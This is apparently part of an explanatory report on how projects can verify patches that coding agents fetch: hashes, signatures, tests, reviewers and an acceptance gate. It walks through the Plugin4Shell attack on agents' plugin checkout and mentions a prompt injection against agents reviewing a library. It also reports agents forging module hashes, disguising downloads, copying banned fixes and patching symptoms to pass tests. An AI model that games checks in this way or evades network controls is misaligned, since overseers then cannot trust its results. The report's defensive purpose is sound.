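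## What can tests, signatures and reviews establish about a retrieved patch?

Hashes, signatures and build records can establish where a patch came from and whether it has changed since somebody reviewed it. Tests can show whether it repairs the code at hand for the inputs they cover. Finding out whether the patch does anything else is harder, because harmful code can come from the right publisher, arrive unaltered and pass every test. Human and model reviewers can look for such code, but both miss some of it.

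### Hashes and version pins

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to make a harmful file with the same hash as a given harmless one, far more than any computer could make. To check a download, an agent gets the expected hash from a source it trusts, computes the hash of the file it received, and rejects the file if the two differ.

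A matching hash shows that the file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier. If that person also reviewed the file, the agent has the reviewed version. But the agent has to get the expected hash through a separate channel, because an attacker who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the hash next to it. A match isn't evidence that the file is correct or safe, because a faulty or malicious file can match its expected hash too.

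Pinning means telling a package manager or agent to use one exact version of code instead of the latest. A branch name doesn't do this, because it refers to the newest commit on the branch. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of GitHub Actions, reusable steps for automated builds, which many projects refer to by the branch name `main`, so each build runs whatever is on that branch at the time. A version number is stricter, since npm and PyPI don't let publishers replace a file they have already released. A hash is stricter still, because it depends only on the contents. Many package managers record the version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, in a lockfile.

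A pin also blocks fixes, so a project pinned to a vulnerable release stays vulnerable until somebody updates the pin. Red Hat points out that a pin covers only the files it names, not the responses a pinned plugin gets from a server while it runs.

### Plugin4Shell

An agent can also fail to enforce a pin. A plugin marketplace lists the address of each plugin's git repository and can pin the plugin to a reviewed commit, which git identifies by a 40-character hash of its contents. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents tried to check out the pinned commit but never verified that they had ended up on it.

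Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains how an attacker could use this against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot:

1. The marketplace pins a plugin to the hash of a reviewed commit.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name is that hash, puts malicious code on it and makes it the default branch.
3. The agent downloads the repository and runs `git checkout` with the hash.
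4. Git finds a branch with that name and switches to the branch instead of the commit.
5. The agent loads the attacker's files, although its settings still show the reviewed hash.

The agent never compares the pinned hash with what it has checked out, so the attacker doesn't need to break the hash function. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit but then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, git's label for whatever it has just fetched, so a default branch with that name could be checked out instead. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, both variants lack a final check of which commit is active. That check takes one git command and a comparison with the pin.

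People who had already installed a plugin were also at risk. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and repeat the same checkout whenever the marketplace changes the pin.

The branch trick works on Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers, but not on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. GitHub cited this rule in response, and the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. When AIR published its report, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI rather than fix it.

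AIR built working attacks against all four agents, which shows that the flaw was real but not that criminals used it. The company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. An attacker would first need to control a plugin's repository, but that may not be rare, since AIR also reports 925 skills already in use whose repositories their maintainers no longer controlled.

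### Signatures and build attestations

A digital signature can show who published a file, which a hash alone cannot. The publisher holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. To sign a file, the publisher's software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to make a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the key and the file. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. The user still has to know whose key it is, and an attacker who steals the private key can sign as the publisher.

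Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys:

1. The publisher's software creates a temporary key pair, and the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to that identity for a few minutes.
3. The software signs the file, records the signature in a public log designed to expose any later alteration, and discards the private key.
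4. The user checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the identity is the expected one.

If an agent doesn't compare the signer's identity with the expected one, a valid signature shows only that somebody signed the file. An attacker who registers an invented package name can validly sign the malicious package under a new account, and every other check will pass.

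Trusted publishing protects uploads to a registry. A maintainer tells PyPI or npm which repository and automated build process may publish a package. When that process runs, the build service gives it a short-lived identity token. If the token matches the maintainer's settings, the registry grants temporary permission to upload. The maintainer no longer needs to store a permanent token that an attacker could steal, but someone who takes over the repository can still publish through the approved process.

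A build attestation is a signed record of how a package was built. The build service fetches a commit, builds the package from it, and signs a record containing the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the build instructions. The user checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the downloaded package, and confirms that the repository and build service are the expected ones. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, grades these records by how hard they are to forge. Its first build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the project's build steps.

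An attestation verifiably links a package to its source, so a review of the source can count as evidence about the package. The attestation does not show that anyone has reviewed the source or that the source is harmless.

### codexui-android

A review of a program's repository can miss malicious code in its published package. Eriksen's *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* describes a web interface for Codex that stole its users' login tokens using code that was in the npm package but never in the GitHub repository. The first line of the program's startup file loaded an extra file, which read the user's saved Codex login and sent it to a server every time the program started. The server's name resembled that of an ordinary error-reporting service.

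Eriksen does not report putting the package through each of the usual checks, but his account is detailed enough to work out how they would probably have gone:

| Check | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Read the source on GitHub | Pass, because the theft code was not there |
| Compare the download with the registry's hash | Pass, because the hash describes the malicious release |
| Confirm which npm account published it | Pass, because the release came from the package's own account |
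| Test the interface | Pass, because it worked as advertised |
| Require an attestation linking the package to the GitHub source | Fail, unless the approved build process itself added the code |
| Build the source and compare the result with the package | Fail, because the package contains extra code |

Comparison with a fresh build is the most direct check, but it can be laborious because many build tools produce slightly different output each time. A reviewer may have to tell harmless differences from a real addition.

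Pinning the package to a release from before the theft code was added would also have protected users. An Android app from the same publisher instead downloaded the latest version of the package at launch, so the app itself could look clean to a scanner when it entered the app store.

It is unclear who added the code. The package's author first claimed to have lost access to the npm account, then replaced that comment with one that did not address the findings. Trusted publishing could have prevented the upload if a thief used a stolen publishing token, but checking the publisher's identity would not have helped if the author added the code. Eriksen reports 27,000 downloads a week and The Hacker News (2026) more than 29,000, though neither figure is a count of victims.

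### Tests, exploit replay and fuzzing

An authentic, unaltered patch can still be wrong for the code, as the timeout fix was on the old branch. Somebody has to run the patched program to find out. A fail-to-pass test shows that the patch changes the result in at least one case that used to fail. Pass-to-pass tests show that it preserves the behaviour they cover. For a security fix, the usual fail-to-pass test is exploit replay, which runs the input that demonstrated the vulnerability (the proof of concept) and checks that it no longer works.

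Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how much a replay misses. They gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, with the proof of concept and the crash report but no web search. They then checked the patches in stages:

1. They replayed the original proof of concept.
2. They tried related inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not a correctly repaired version. They found these by fuzzing, which generates large numbers of varied inputs automatically.
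3. They ran harmless inputs and compared the program's output with that of the repaired version. They also looked for new memory errors and ran the project's tests.

The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent's patch passed. The average for related inputs is calculated from the published results for the 11 agents.

| Agent | Original proof of concept | Related crashing inputs | Behaviour checks | All checks |
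|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

A check that only replayed the proof of concept would have overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83 (83.1 / 45.3). It would also have made GPT-5, which solved far fewer tasks than the best agents, look almost as good as them.

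Agents often stopped the crash without repairing its cause. One SEC-bench task, from an older benchmark that Shen and colleagues also used, involved mruby, an implementation of Ruby. Its compiler mishandled long argument lists, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The developers corrected the compiler, but the agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check blocked the proof of concept, but a similar operation on arrays still crashed, and some inputs now silently produced wrong results. In a *PatchBench* task on nDPI, a network-analysis library, an agent deleted the whole feature that contained the crash.

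Comparing outputs caught errors that the other checks missed. Without that comparison, the average share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none fixed the vulnerability. But in a manual review, about 7% of the Codex patches that had passed every check still left part of the cause unrepaired.

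Someone who retrieves a patch rarely has a correctly repaired version of their own code to compare the result with. They can compare the patched program with the unpatched one, but they must decide which differences the fix was supposed to make. For a backport, upstream's fixed release could serve as a partial reference, although it would not reveal a fault that both versions share. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025) had already combined fuzzing with comparison of the internal state of individual functions. Shen and colleagues argue that comparing internal state can reject good patches, because two correct programs may work differently inside.

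Passing tests also don't show where a patch came from. Shen and colleagues classed an average of 25% of three agents' patches on SEC-bench as memorised because they were so similar to the developers' own. The share was 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and could not explore the project. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall a fix, but it could also help a model work out the same fix independently. The share was close to zero on *PatchBench* itself, where they had moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewritten the surrounding code so that the original fix no longer fitted.

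1Password's researchers also found many patches that satisfied a test without removing the flaw. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recent vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 26.0% of 6,080 patches met this standard. Another 53.9% failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or both. noze's *Model-generated patches* reports that the remaining 20.1% fixed the flaw but altered behaviour, and that more than a third of the successful patches blocked the proof of concept instead of removing the cause.

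The 26.0% figure is not very reliable. Mierczuk and colleagues gave the models incorrect or incomplete information in some of the prompts, and 1Password acknowledges that success rates varied considerably between the six vulnerabilities. The 6,080 attempts include about a thousand at each vulnerability, so the average could be quite different for another six. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, lists arithmetic errors and inconsistencies in the paper, and cites a post in which the security company Trail of Bits calls the benchmark misleading. These critics are not entirely independent, since Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, which was OpenAI's partner in a project to patch open-source software.

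Agents wrote the patches in both studies, so the results bear on how strong the checks are, not on how often retrieved fixes fail. For *PatchBench*, Shen and colleagues also examined the upstream developers' original patches and found that some commits labelled as security fixes did not remove the cause of the vulnerability, and that many contained unrelated changes. They discarded the tasks with inadequate fixes and removed the unrelated changes from the rest. An agent that retrieves such a commit and only replays the proof of concept would neither reject an inadequate fix nor remove unrelated changes.

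### Human and model reviewers

Reviewers can reject a patch for problems that no test covers, such as an unexplained network connection. They can also judge whether a fix suits the code if they read the functions it depends on as well as the diff. Their approval applies only to the version they read, so it covers a later download only if a hash or attestation links that download to the reviewed version.

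The best evidence for human review comes from researchers who examined patches that had already passed automated checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* cites a study of Claude Code, running the old Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 63 vulnerabilities from a US government competition. The agent repaired 33 of them correctly, about 62% of the patches that passed the automated checks. So reviewers must have rejected about 20 patches that had compiled, passed the tests and stopped the crash.

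Those reviewers knew which vulnerability each patch was supposed to fix and were looking for mistakes. A tired maintainer reading a stranger's diff is in a worse position to find them. The study also treats the reviewers' verdict as correct, so it cannot measure how many errors they missed.

Models can review far more code, but their accuracy depends on what they examine. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether code was secure. It was right 61.16% of the time when it read the source code and 87.99% when it read execution traces. An execution trace records one run of the program, including its inputs, outputs and side effects. With a trace, the reviewer only has to decide whether that run broke a security rule, rather than imagine the many possible runs of the source code.

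Their system, FALCON, produces such traces in three steps. A model writes scripts that attack the functions a patch has changed, without stating what the correct result would be. The system discards scripts that fake a violation, for example by performing the forbidden operation themselves. It then runs the rest in a sandbox and inspects the traces, first for crashes, then with 21 fixed rules, and finally with a model for cases that are still unclear. If no script gives usable evidence, the system reports that outcome separately and does not call the patch secure.

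Le and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent revises its code in response to a reviewer. GPT-5.4 mini had five rounds to improve its programs with each kind of feedback, and hidden tests measured whether the programs actually improved.

| Source of feedback | Change in share it judged secure | Change in share that worked and was secure on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
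| CodeQL, a tool that analyses code without running it | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model reading the source code | +16.0 points | No improvement |
| A model writing attack tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The model that read the source code approved more and more programs, even though the programs had not become more secure. The same could happen with a retrieved patch, because an attacker can revise it in private until a popular reviewing model approves it.

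On a benchmark of 186 Python tasks, FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's patches that passed the security tests from 20.25% to 25.27%, averaged over three agents, so about three quarters still failed. Without FALCON, one of those agents passed the functional tests on 93.01% of tasks and the security tests on 28.49%. FALCON looks for vulnerabilities that an attack can trigger. However, code that steals credentials only on certain machines, or after a certain date, might do nothing suspicious during a short run in a sandbox.

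An attacker can also use the code under review to target the model reviewing it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine when the user had only asked Claude Code or Codex to assess a third-party library.

### An example with 1,000 patches

Good test results offer little protection against malicious patches. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents fetch 1,000 patches, of which 30 do not suit the code and 2 are malicious but also fix the bug. The tests reject 80% of the unsuitable patches, none of the malicious ones and none of the good ones.

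| Patch | Fetched | Accepted after tests | Share before tests | Share after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and harmless | 968 | 968 | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Unsuitable | 30 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Malicious but functional | 2 | 2 | 0.200% | 0.205% |
| Total | 1,000 | 976 | 100% | 100% |

The tests are clearly worth running, since they cut the share of unsuitable patches by about four-fifths. But the odds that a patch is malicious go from 2 in 998 before the tests to 2 in 974 after them. In general, the odds after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by

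P(pass | malicious) / P(pass | not malicious).

Here that ratio is 1 / (974/998), or about 1.02, so passing the tests barely changes the odds of malice. Better tests would not help. If they caught all 30 unsuitable patches, the odds of malice among accepted patches would rise slightly to 2:968, because the tests would have removed only non-malicious patches.

To reduce the number of malicious patches, we need a check that they are more likely to fail than harmless ones. Suppose one of the two malicious patches comes from an impostor and the other from a maintainer's stolen account. Confirming the publisher's identity would stop the impostor's patch but probably not the other. A reviewer might catch that one by reading the code, but would also raise some false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly suspected just 1% of the 974 patches that are not malicious, there would be about ten false alarms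 for the one remaining malicious patch.

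## How could verification be required before a retrieved patch is accepted?

A project can require verification with an acceptance gate, which blocks any change from the main branch until it has passed specified checks on a machine the agent cannot alter. The gate keeps unchecked changes out even if the agent ignores an instruction to run the checks. Researchers have tested several parts of such a gate, mostly on benchmarks, but nobody seems to have measured a complete one on patches that agents retrieve in real work.

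### Asking for a check and requiring one

Instructions change what agents do, as NVIDIA's instruction against copying and the FixedBench experiments showed. But agents in Compagna's tests copied fixes despite a ban, and an agent that follows an instruction to check still judges its own result.

An agent's judgement of its own patches is often poor. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model repeatedly audit its own patches on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model changed nothing in 78% to 85% of the audits. It solved 184 tasks and took more than four times as many steps as a single-attempt procedure that solved 189. The model's own tests were also lenient. On a fixed set of correct and incorrect patches, only 26.8% of the patches its tests accepted were correct, and training raised this to 41.7%. Both figures depend on how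 many incorrect patches the set contains, but they are a good reason not to let an agent's own tests decide whether a patch is accepted.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* removed the line in its task text that told agents not to edit the tests. Its grading program now undoes any changes to test files, so an agent gains nothing by making them. Jarmak draws the same distinction between instruction and enforcement for reviews. An advisory review can reject a change that goes ahead anyway, whereas an effective gate connects the decision to something that can stop the change.

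*RETRACE and Independent Patch Verification*, a post on a blog about Codex, gives two ways to make the agent compare its patch with the bug report. One is a paragraph in `AGENTS.md`, which the agent may ignore. The other is a hook, a script that Codex runs automatically after certain actions, even if the agent forgets about it, and that can return an error to the agent. But the published example responds only to Codex's own patching tool and examines only uncommitted changes. It would miss an upstream commit that the agent cherry-picked from the shell, because the patching tool would never run and git would already have committed the change. A hook is useful for early feedback, but the project still has to enforce the check when it accepts the change.

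Coding agents' default settings usually control which commands may run. Claude Code, for example, normally asks the user before running a command that could change something. These controls don't establish whether anyone has tested the resulting code. Nesbitt's *Package security defenses for AI agents* (2026) notes that most AI coding platforms also don't pass warnings from package-security tools to their agents.

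Official guidance supports the general idea of requiring verification. The US standards agency NIST asks organisations, in its *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022), to verify that third-party components meet their requirements. OWASP, a software-security foundation, advises in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications that other systems should enforce permissions, so that the model doesn't decide what is allowed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a guide in 2025 to writing security instructions for coding assistants, but these have the same limits as any other instructions. After a self-spreading attack on npm in September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised developers to pin packages to versions released before the attack. This guidance covers software security more broadly, so a team still has to work out its own procedure for patches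 that agents retrieve.

### The procedure

A gate for retrieved patches could work as follows:

1. Record the source. A program that handles the agent's network requests saves the address, the commit or version number, and a hash of what it downloads.
2. Fetch the code into an isolated workspace. The workspace contains no passwords, keys or tokens, and package managers in it do not run install scripts.
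3. Show that the bug occurs. A test must fail on the unmodified project for the reason given in the bug report.
4. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project. Nothing else from the agent's workspace comes with it, including installed packages and changed settings.
5. Run the tests. The fail-to-pass tests must now pass, and the pass-to-pass tests must still pass.
6. Compare the change with the scope of the task. The gate lists every changed file, dependency and permission, and a person has to approve anything the task did not call for.
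7. Log the evidence. The log holds the source, the hash of the patch, the versions of the tests and the environment, and the results.
8. Let a component the agent cannot edit decide. It reads the log, and the server that hosts the main branch refuses the change without its approval.

The tests in steps 3 and 5 run project code and, after step 4, retrieved code, so the machines that run them need the same isolation as the workspace in step 2.

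Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the exact versions of the patch, checking program and environment. If the agent edits the patch after it passes, the edited patch is a new candidate and needs its own verdict. This prevents a common mistake, in which an agent tests its work and then makes one more change without retesting. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, three open-weight models had about twice the odds of solving a task when they ran tests after their last edit. This is only a correlation, and agents may be more likely to test when a task is going well.

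### One patch at the gate

The invented timeout fix from earlier, which waits 500 milliseconds upstream but 500 seconds on the project's old branch, shows how the gate would work. In the project's test, a stand-in server never responds, and the program must report an error within two seconds. Suppose the agent submits the upstream patch unchanged and then makes two more attempts.

| Check | First attempt: `timeout=500` | Second attempt: `timeout=0.5` and a newer network library | Third attempt: `timeout=0.5` |
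|---|---|---|---|
| Silent-server test on the unmodified code | Fails, as it should | Fails, as it should | Fails, as it should |
| Patch applies to a fresh copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent-server test on the patched code | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Existing tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Change stays within the task's scope | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decision | Reject | Ask a person | Accept |

After the first rejection, the agent receives the output of the failed test, opens the definition of `fetch` and finds that the old version counts in seconds. It corrects the number, but it also runs an ordinary install command that upgrades a library. The upgrade is unrelated to the bug report, so the gate refers the patch to a person. The agent can avoid this delay by submitting the correction alone as a third attempt. The log for that attempt records both the upstream commit and the agent's edit,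 so a later reader can see which part the upstream maintainers reviewed.

If the agent sees the test output, it can tailor its code to the test, as agents did in *Building to the Test*. It could add a special case for the stand-in server's address. The gate can guard against this by running a second test whose details the agent never sees, with a different address and a server that sends half a reply and then stops. Each rejection still reveals a little about the hidden test, so the gate also needs to limit the number of attempts.

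Approval requests also become less useful if they come too often, because a person who has approved fifty harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely. In this example, a person sees at most one request, about one unexpected dependency, with the test results attached. Nesbitt says agents can tolerate friction better than humans, which is a good reason to send ordinary failures back to the agent.

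### When no test exists

A gate that relied on a ready-made fail-to-pass test would often have no test to run. *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) cites a study of 160 popular GitHub repositories in which, on average, 63% of the merged pull requests that changed production code did not touch a test file, though existing tests may have covered some of those changes.

If a patch has no test, a model can write one. ADAPT gives an agent the changed code and has it propose tests. It then runs each test on the code before and after the change, and counts only the tests that fail before and pass after. Once it has at least one such test, ADAPT also lists the changed lines that these tests have not executed.

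Haratian and colleagues tried ADAPT on 426 changes to Python projects. With GPT-5 mini, it produced at least one valid test for 89.9% of the changes, at an average cost of $0.04 and a little over three minutes per change. With the older GPT-4o, it succeeded on 62.0%, compared with 35.4% for an earlier tool using the same model. Only 14.8% of the individual tests the two models submitted for checking were valid, so running every test on both versions removed many useless ones.

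ADAPT is never given the bug report and treats the changed code as the correct specification. For the faulty timeout patch, it could write a test to check that `fetch` receives 500. That test would fail before the patch and pass after it, even though the program would still hang for eight minutes. Haratian and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion measures sensitivity to a change, not correctness.

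In a gate, the new test should come from the bug report, and whoever writes it should not see the retrieved patch. Running the test on the code with and without the patch, as ADAPT does, can then confirm that the test detects a difference. ADAPT also lists the lines that were not executed. A person can look at those first, because a retrieved patch may contain lines unrelated to the bug.

Mohsin and colleagues used a similar method to guide the search for a patch. Their system ran a reproduction of the bug on the code with and without the patch, and gave no credit to a reproduction that passed both times. It solved 264 of the 500 tasks, while eight independent, unchecked attempts per task solved 234 and took more than twice as many steps. The system still took about three times as many steps as a single attempt.

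Sometimes nobody can reproduce the bug, perhaps because it depends on rare timing or on hardware the project does not have. The gate should then record that the fix is untested and send it to a person for review. If the person accepts it, the log should still show that nobody reproduced the bug. Treating a missing test as a pass would let the agent easily bypass the gate.

### Grading in a clean copy

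The best evidence for step 4 comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The benchmark used to run its tests in the workspace where the agent had just worked. To show how little passing the tests could prove, the maintainers wrote a scripted agent that fixed nothing. It replaced the program that runs Python with a script that printed "PASSED", and it received full marks.

The agents that forged or edited Go modules, as described earlier, exploited the same weakness, though only in a few runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented hashes or edited stored modules in 3 of 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, each forged a version of a module and added an invented hash for it to `go.sum`, the file where Go records the hash it expects. All of these attempts passed in the agent's workspace but failed in the clean copy because the forged modules were not part of the patch.

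A fresh copy cannot reveal a forgery inside the patch itself, such as a new folder that imitates a missing library, so the maintainers separately search patches for signs of one. They look for instructions that redirect a dependency to a local folder, hashes of modules that the original environment did not contain, and large new folders that resemble another company's library. Step 6 of the gate could include the same searches.

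The grading program can also reject good work. In 44 runs, the old grader failed because the agent had edited a sample file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The maintainers fixed this by restoring such files before adding the tests. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) also grade each patch in a fresh copy with the test files restored. When they built the benchmark, they ran the relevant tests five times and discarded tasks with unstable results. A project that wants a reliable gate needs a similar check for unstable tests, because a test that fails at random will block good patches and lead people to ignore the gate.

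### Comparing the patch with the bug report

A retrieved patch may work perfectly but solve a different problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, developed a method called RETRACE that looks for this mismatch without running tests:

1. A model reads the bug report and the trajectory, but not the patch, and writes down the evidence, the reasoning and the intended repair.
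2. The model then reads the patch and the trajectory with the bug report removed, and describes the problem the patch appears to solve.
3. It compares this description with the real bug report, and the patch with the intended repair. If they disagree, it sends the agent a plan for revising the patch.

Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with a simpler method, in which the model reviews its own patch against the bug report. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each method solved.

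| Agent and model | Tasks | No review | Self-review | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

With RETRACE, mini-SWE-agent's average cost per task fell from $0.07 to $0.06 using GPT-5 mini and from $0.07 to $0.05 using MiniMax. Li and colleagues attribute this to cheap reuse of text the model had already processed and to less aimless exploration.

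Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller gains may be partly due to chance. With OpenHands and GPT-5 mini, ordinary self-review produced 19 of the 23 extra solutions, which suggests that most of that gain came from having any review at all. RETRACE also does not act as a gate by itself, because it stops at its revision limit even if it still finds a mismatch. Li and colleagues do not report how often it approves a wrong patch.

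For retrieved code, RETRACE could flag a fix for the wrong bug or a commit that contains unrelated changes. It would probably miss the timeout error, because "the program can wait forever for a reply" describes both the bug report and the problem the faulty patch tries to solve. The experiments also do not address the fact that the agent has often read the upstream commit message, which describes the problem. Step 2 would have to hide that message as well as the bug report.

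### Knowing that code was retrieved

Some checks, such as confirming the publisher or looking for later corrections, make sense only for code from an outside source. The gate can apply them only if it can detect that the agent retrieved code.

The simplest evidence of retrieval is a log of downloads. The log should come from the network, because an agent can save a file to disk and copy it without displaying its contents in the trajectory. Blocking every other download route also helps. In one run of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Gemini disguised a request for a Go module as traffic to its own model provider, and the network controls blocked it. The acceptance check also needs a record of file reads, to cover fixes already on the local disk.

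A log of downloads shows what the agent could have copied. To find out whether it did, the gate can compare the submitted lines with the downloaded text. One common method breaks both into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens, where a token is a name, number or symbol. If P is the set of runs in the lines the patch adds and F is the set in the downloaded text, the share of the patch that appears in the download is

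|P ∩ F| / |P|.

A patch with 40 different runs, 36 of which appear in an upstream commit, scores 0.9 and is almost certainly a copy. The comparison must leave out unchanged lines, because the local and upstream projects share most of their code. Very short fixes also need care, since two people may well write the same single line independently.

Paraphrasing easily defeats this measure. Each token belongs to as many as five runs, so renaming a variable that occurs six times could break 30 of the 40 runs and reduce the score from 0.9 to 0.25 or less. The gate can replace all names with a placeholder before comparing, but this makes unrelated code look more alike. Neither version of the test would detect a fix that the agent had read and rewritten with a different structure.

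When an agent recalls a patch from memory, there is no download to compare it with. Even a perfect record of downloads and file reads would have covered only about a quarter of the copying that Compagna confirmed. However, the ban on recovering fixes in that audit may have made memory the source of a larger share of the copying than it would be in ordinary work.

Labels on commits can show later readers where a patch came from. For example, `git cherry-pick -x` adds the original commit's hash to the new commit message. But an agent can omit or invent such a label, so the label is more trustworthy if the gate writes it from its own log.

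The alternative is to require the same checks for every change, whatever its origin. The tests, the fresh copy and the scope check work equally well on code that the agent retrieved, remembered or wrote. Checking only retrieved code would also encourage agents to disguise it, since a paraphrased fix would face fewer checks. The drawback is that small original changes must go through the full procedure too, although most teams already run their tests on every change.

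Even when every change is gated, a patch's source matters because tests cannot show who published the patch or whether upstream has since corrected it. It seems best to apply steps 3 to 8 to every change and to check the publisher and version as well whenever the log shows a source. If the log misses a copied fix, the fix still goes through steps 3 to 8 but skips the publisher and version checks.

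### Controls in package managers

Package managers now provide part of step 2, though their defaults differ. In July 2026, npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. It also blocks dependencies from git repositories or web addresses unless the user permits them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Another package manager, pnpm, blocked install scripts 18 months earlier and in April 2026 began holding back new package releases for 24 hours, according to blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*, which takes its dates from the npm registry.

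| Tool | Code that runs during installation | Delay for new releases | Lockfiles and hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocked unless the project allows it | Off by default | `npm ci` installs only what the lockfile lists |
| pnpm 11 and later | Blocked unless the project allows it | 24 hours by default | Recent versions stop if a package's hash doesn't match |
| pip 26.1 | Allowed when a package builds from source; `--only-binary :all:` prevents this | Optional | Checks hashes if the requirements file lists them |
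| uv 0.12 | Allowed when a package builds from source; `--no-build` prevents this | Optional | Records hashes in its lockfile |

An agent may be able to change these settings. npm keeps its list of permitted scripts in `package.json`, an ordinary project file, and a single command approves every pending script. Agents will have legitimate reasons to use that command, because the block also stops packages that compile code for the user's machine, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) notes. So the gate should treat a newly permitted script as a change of scope and refer it to a person.

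A delay gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malware before anybody installs it. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), also by Nesbitt, cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks through software packages. In eight of them, the harmful version was available for less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have stopped most of them. A delay that short does little against malware that stays in use for months, such as PromptMink's `@validate-sdk/v2`.

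A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so several tools make exceptions. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing upgrades, waits three days by default but lets security updates through at once. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts its delay when the version a project already uses has a published security warning. Hex's rule is sensible for agents because the exception depends on a warning about the old version, not on whether the new package is described as urgent. A fix that appears before the warning still has to wait, unless a person makes an exception. A project that waives the delay can still require the fix to pass its tests.

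These delays apply to published packages. An agent that cherry-picks a commit from an upstream repository avoids them, so the gate would have to set its own minimum age for commits or require a review of very recent ones.

A team should also test that its controls work. Nesbitt's *Package manager trends* (2026) reports that, in an attack on the build tool Nx, an old version of pnpm ignored the setting for a minimum release age. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting. According to the same post, in 14 of 16 weeks at least one package tool fixed a flaw that could let a package write files outside its own folder. Disabling install scripts doesn't prevent this, so the workspace also needs to be isolated.

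In an April survey, Nesbitt recommends further controls for agents in particular. An agent should install exactly what the lockfile lists, and if a task needs a new dependency, it should submit the lockfile change for review before continuing. A list of permitted registries and packages would stop an agent from installing an unfamiliar package that an attacker has registered. A short delay would not stop this if the attacker had registered the name weeks earlier. Nesbitt also suggests logging failed installs, because an attacker may later register a name that doesn't exist yet. The survey does not test these controls, so it does not show how many attacks each would stop.

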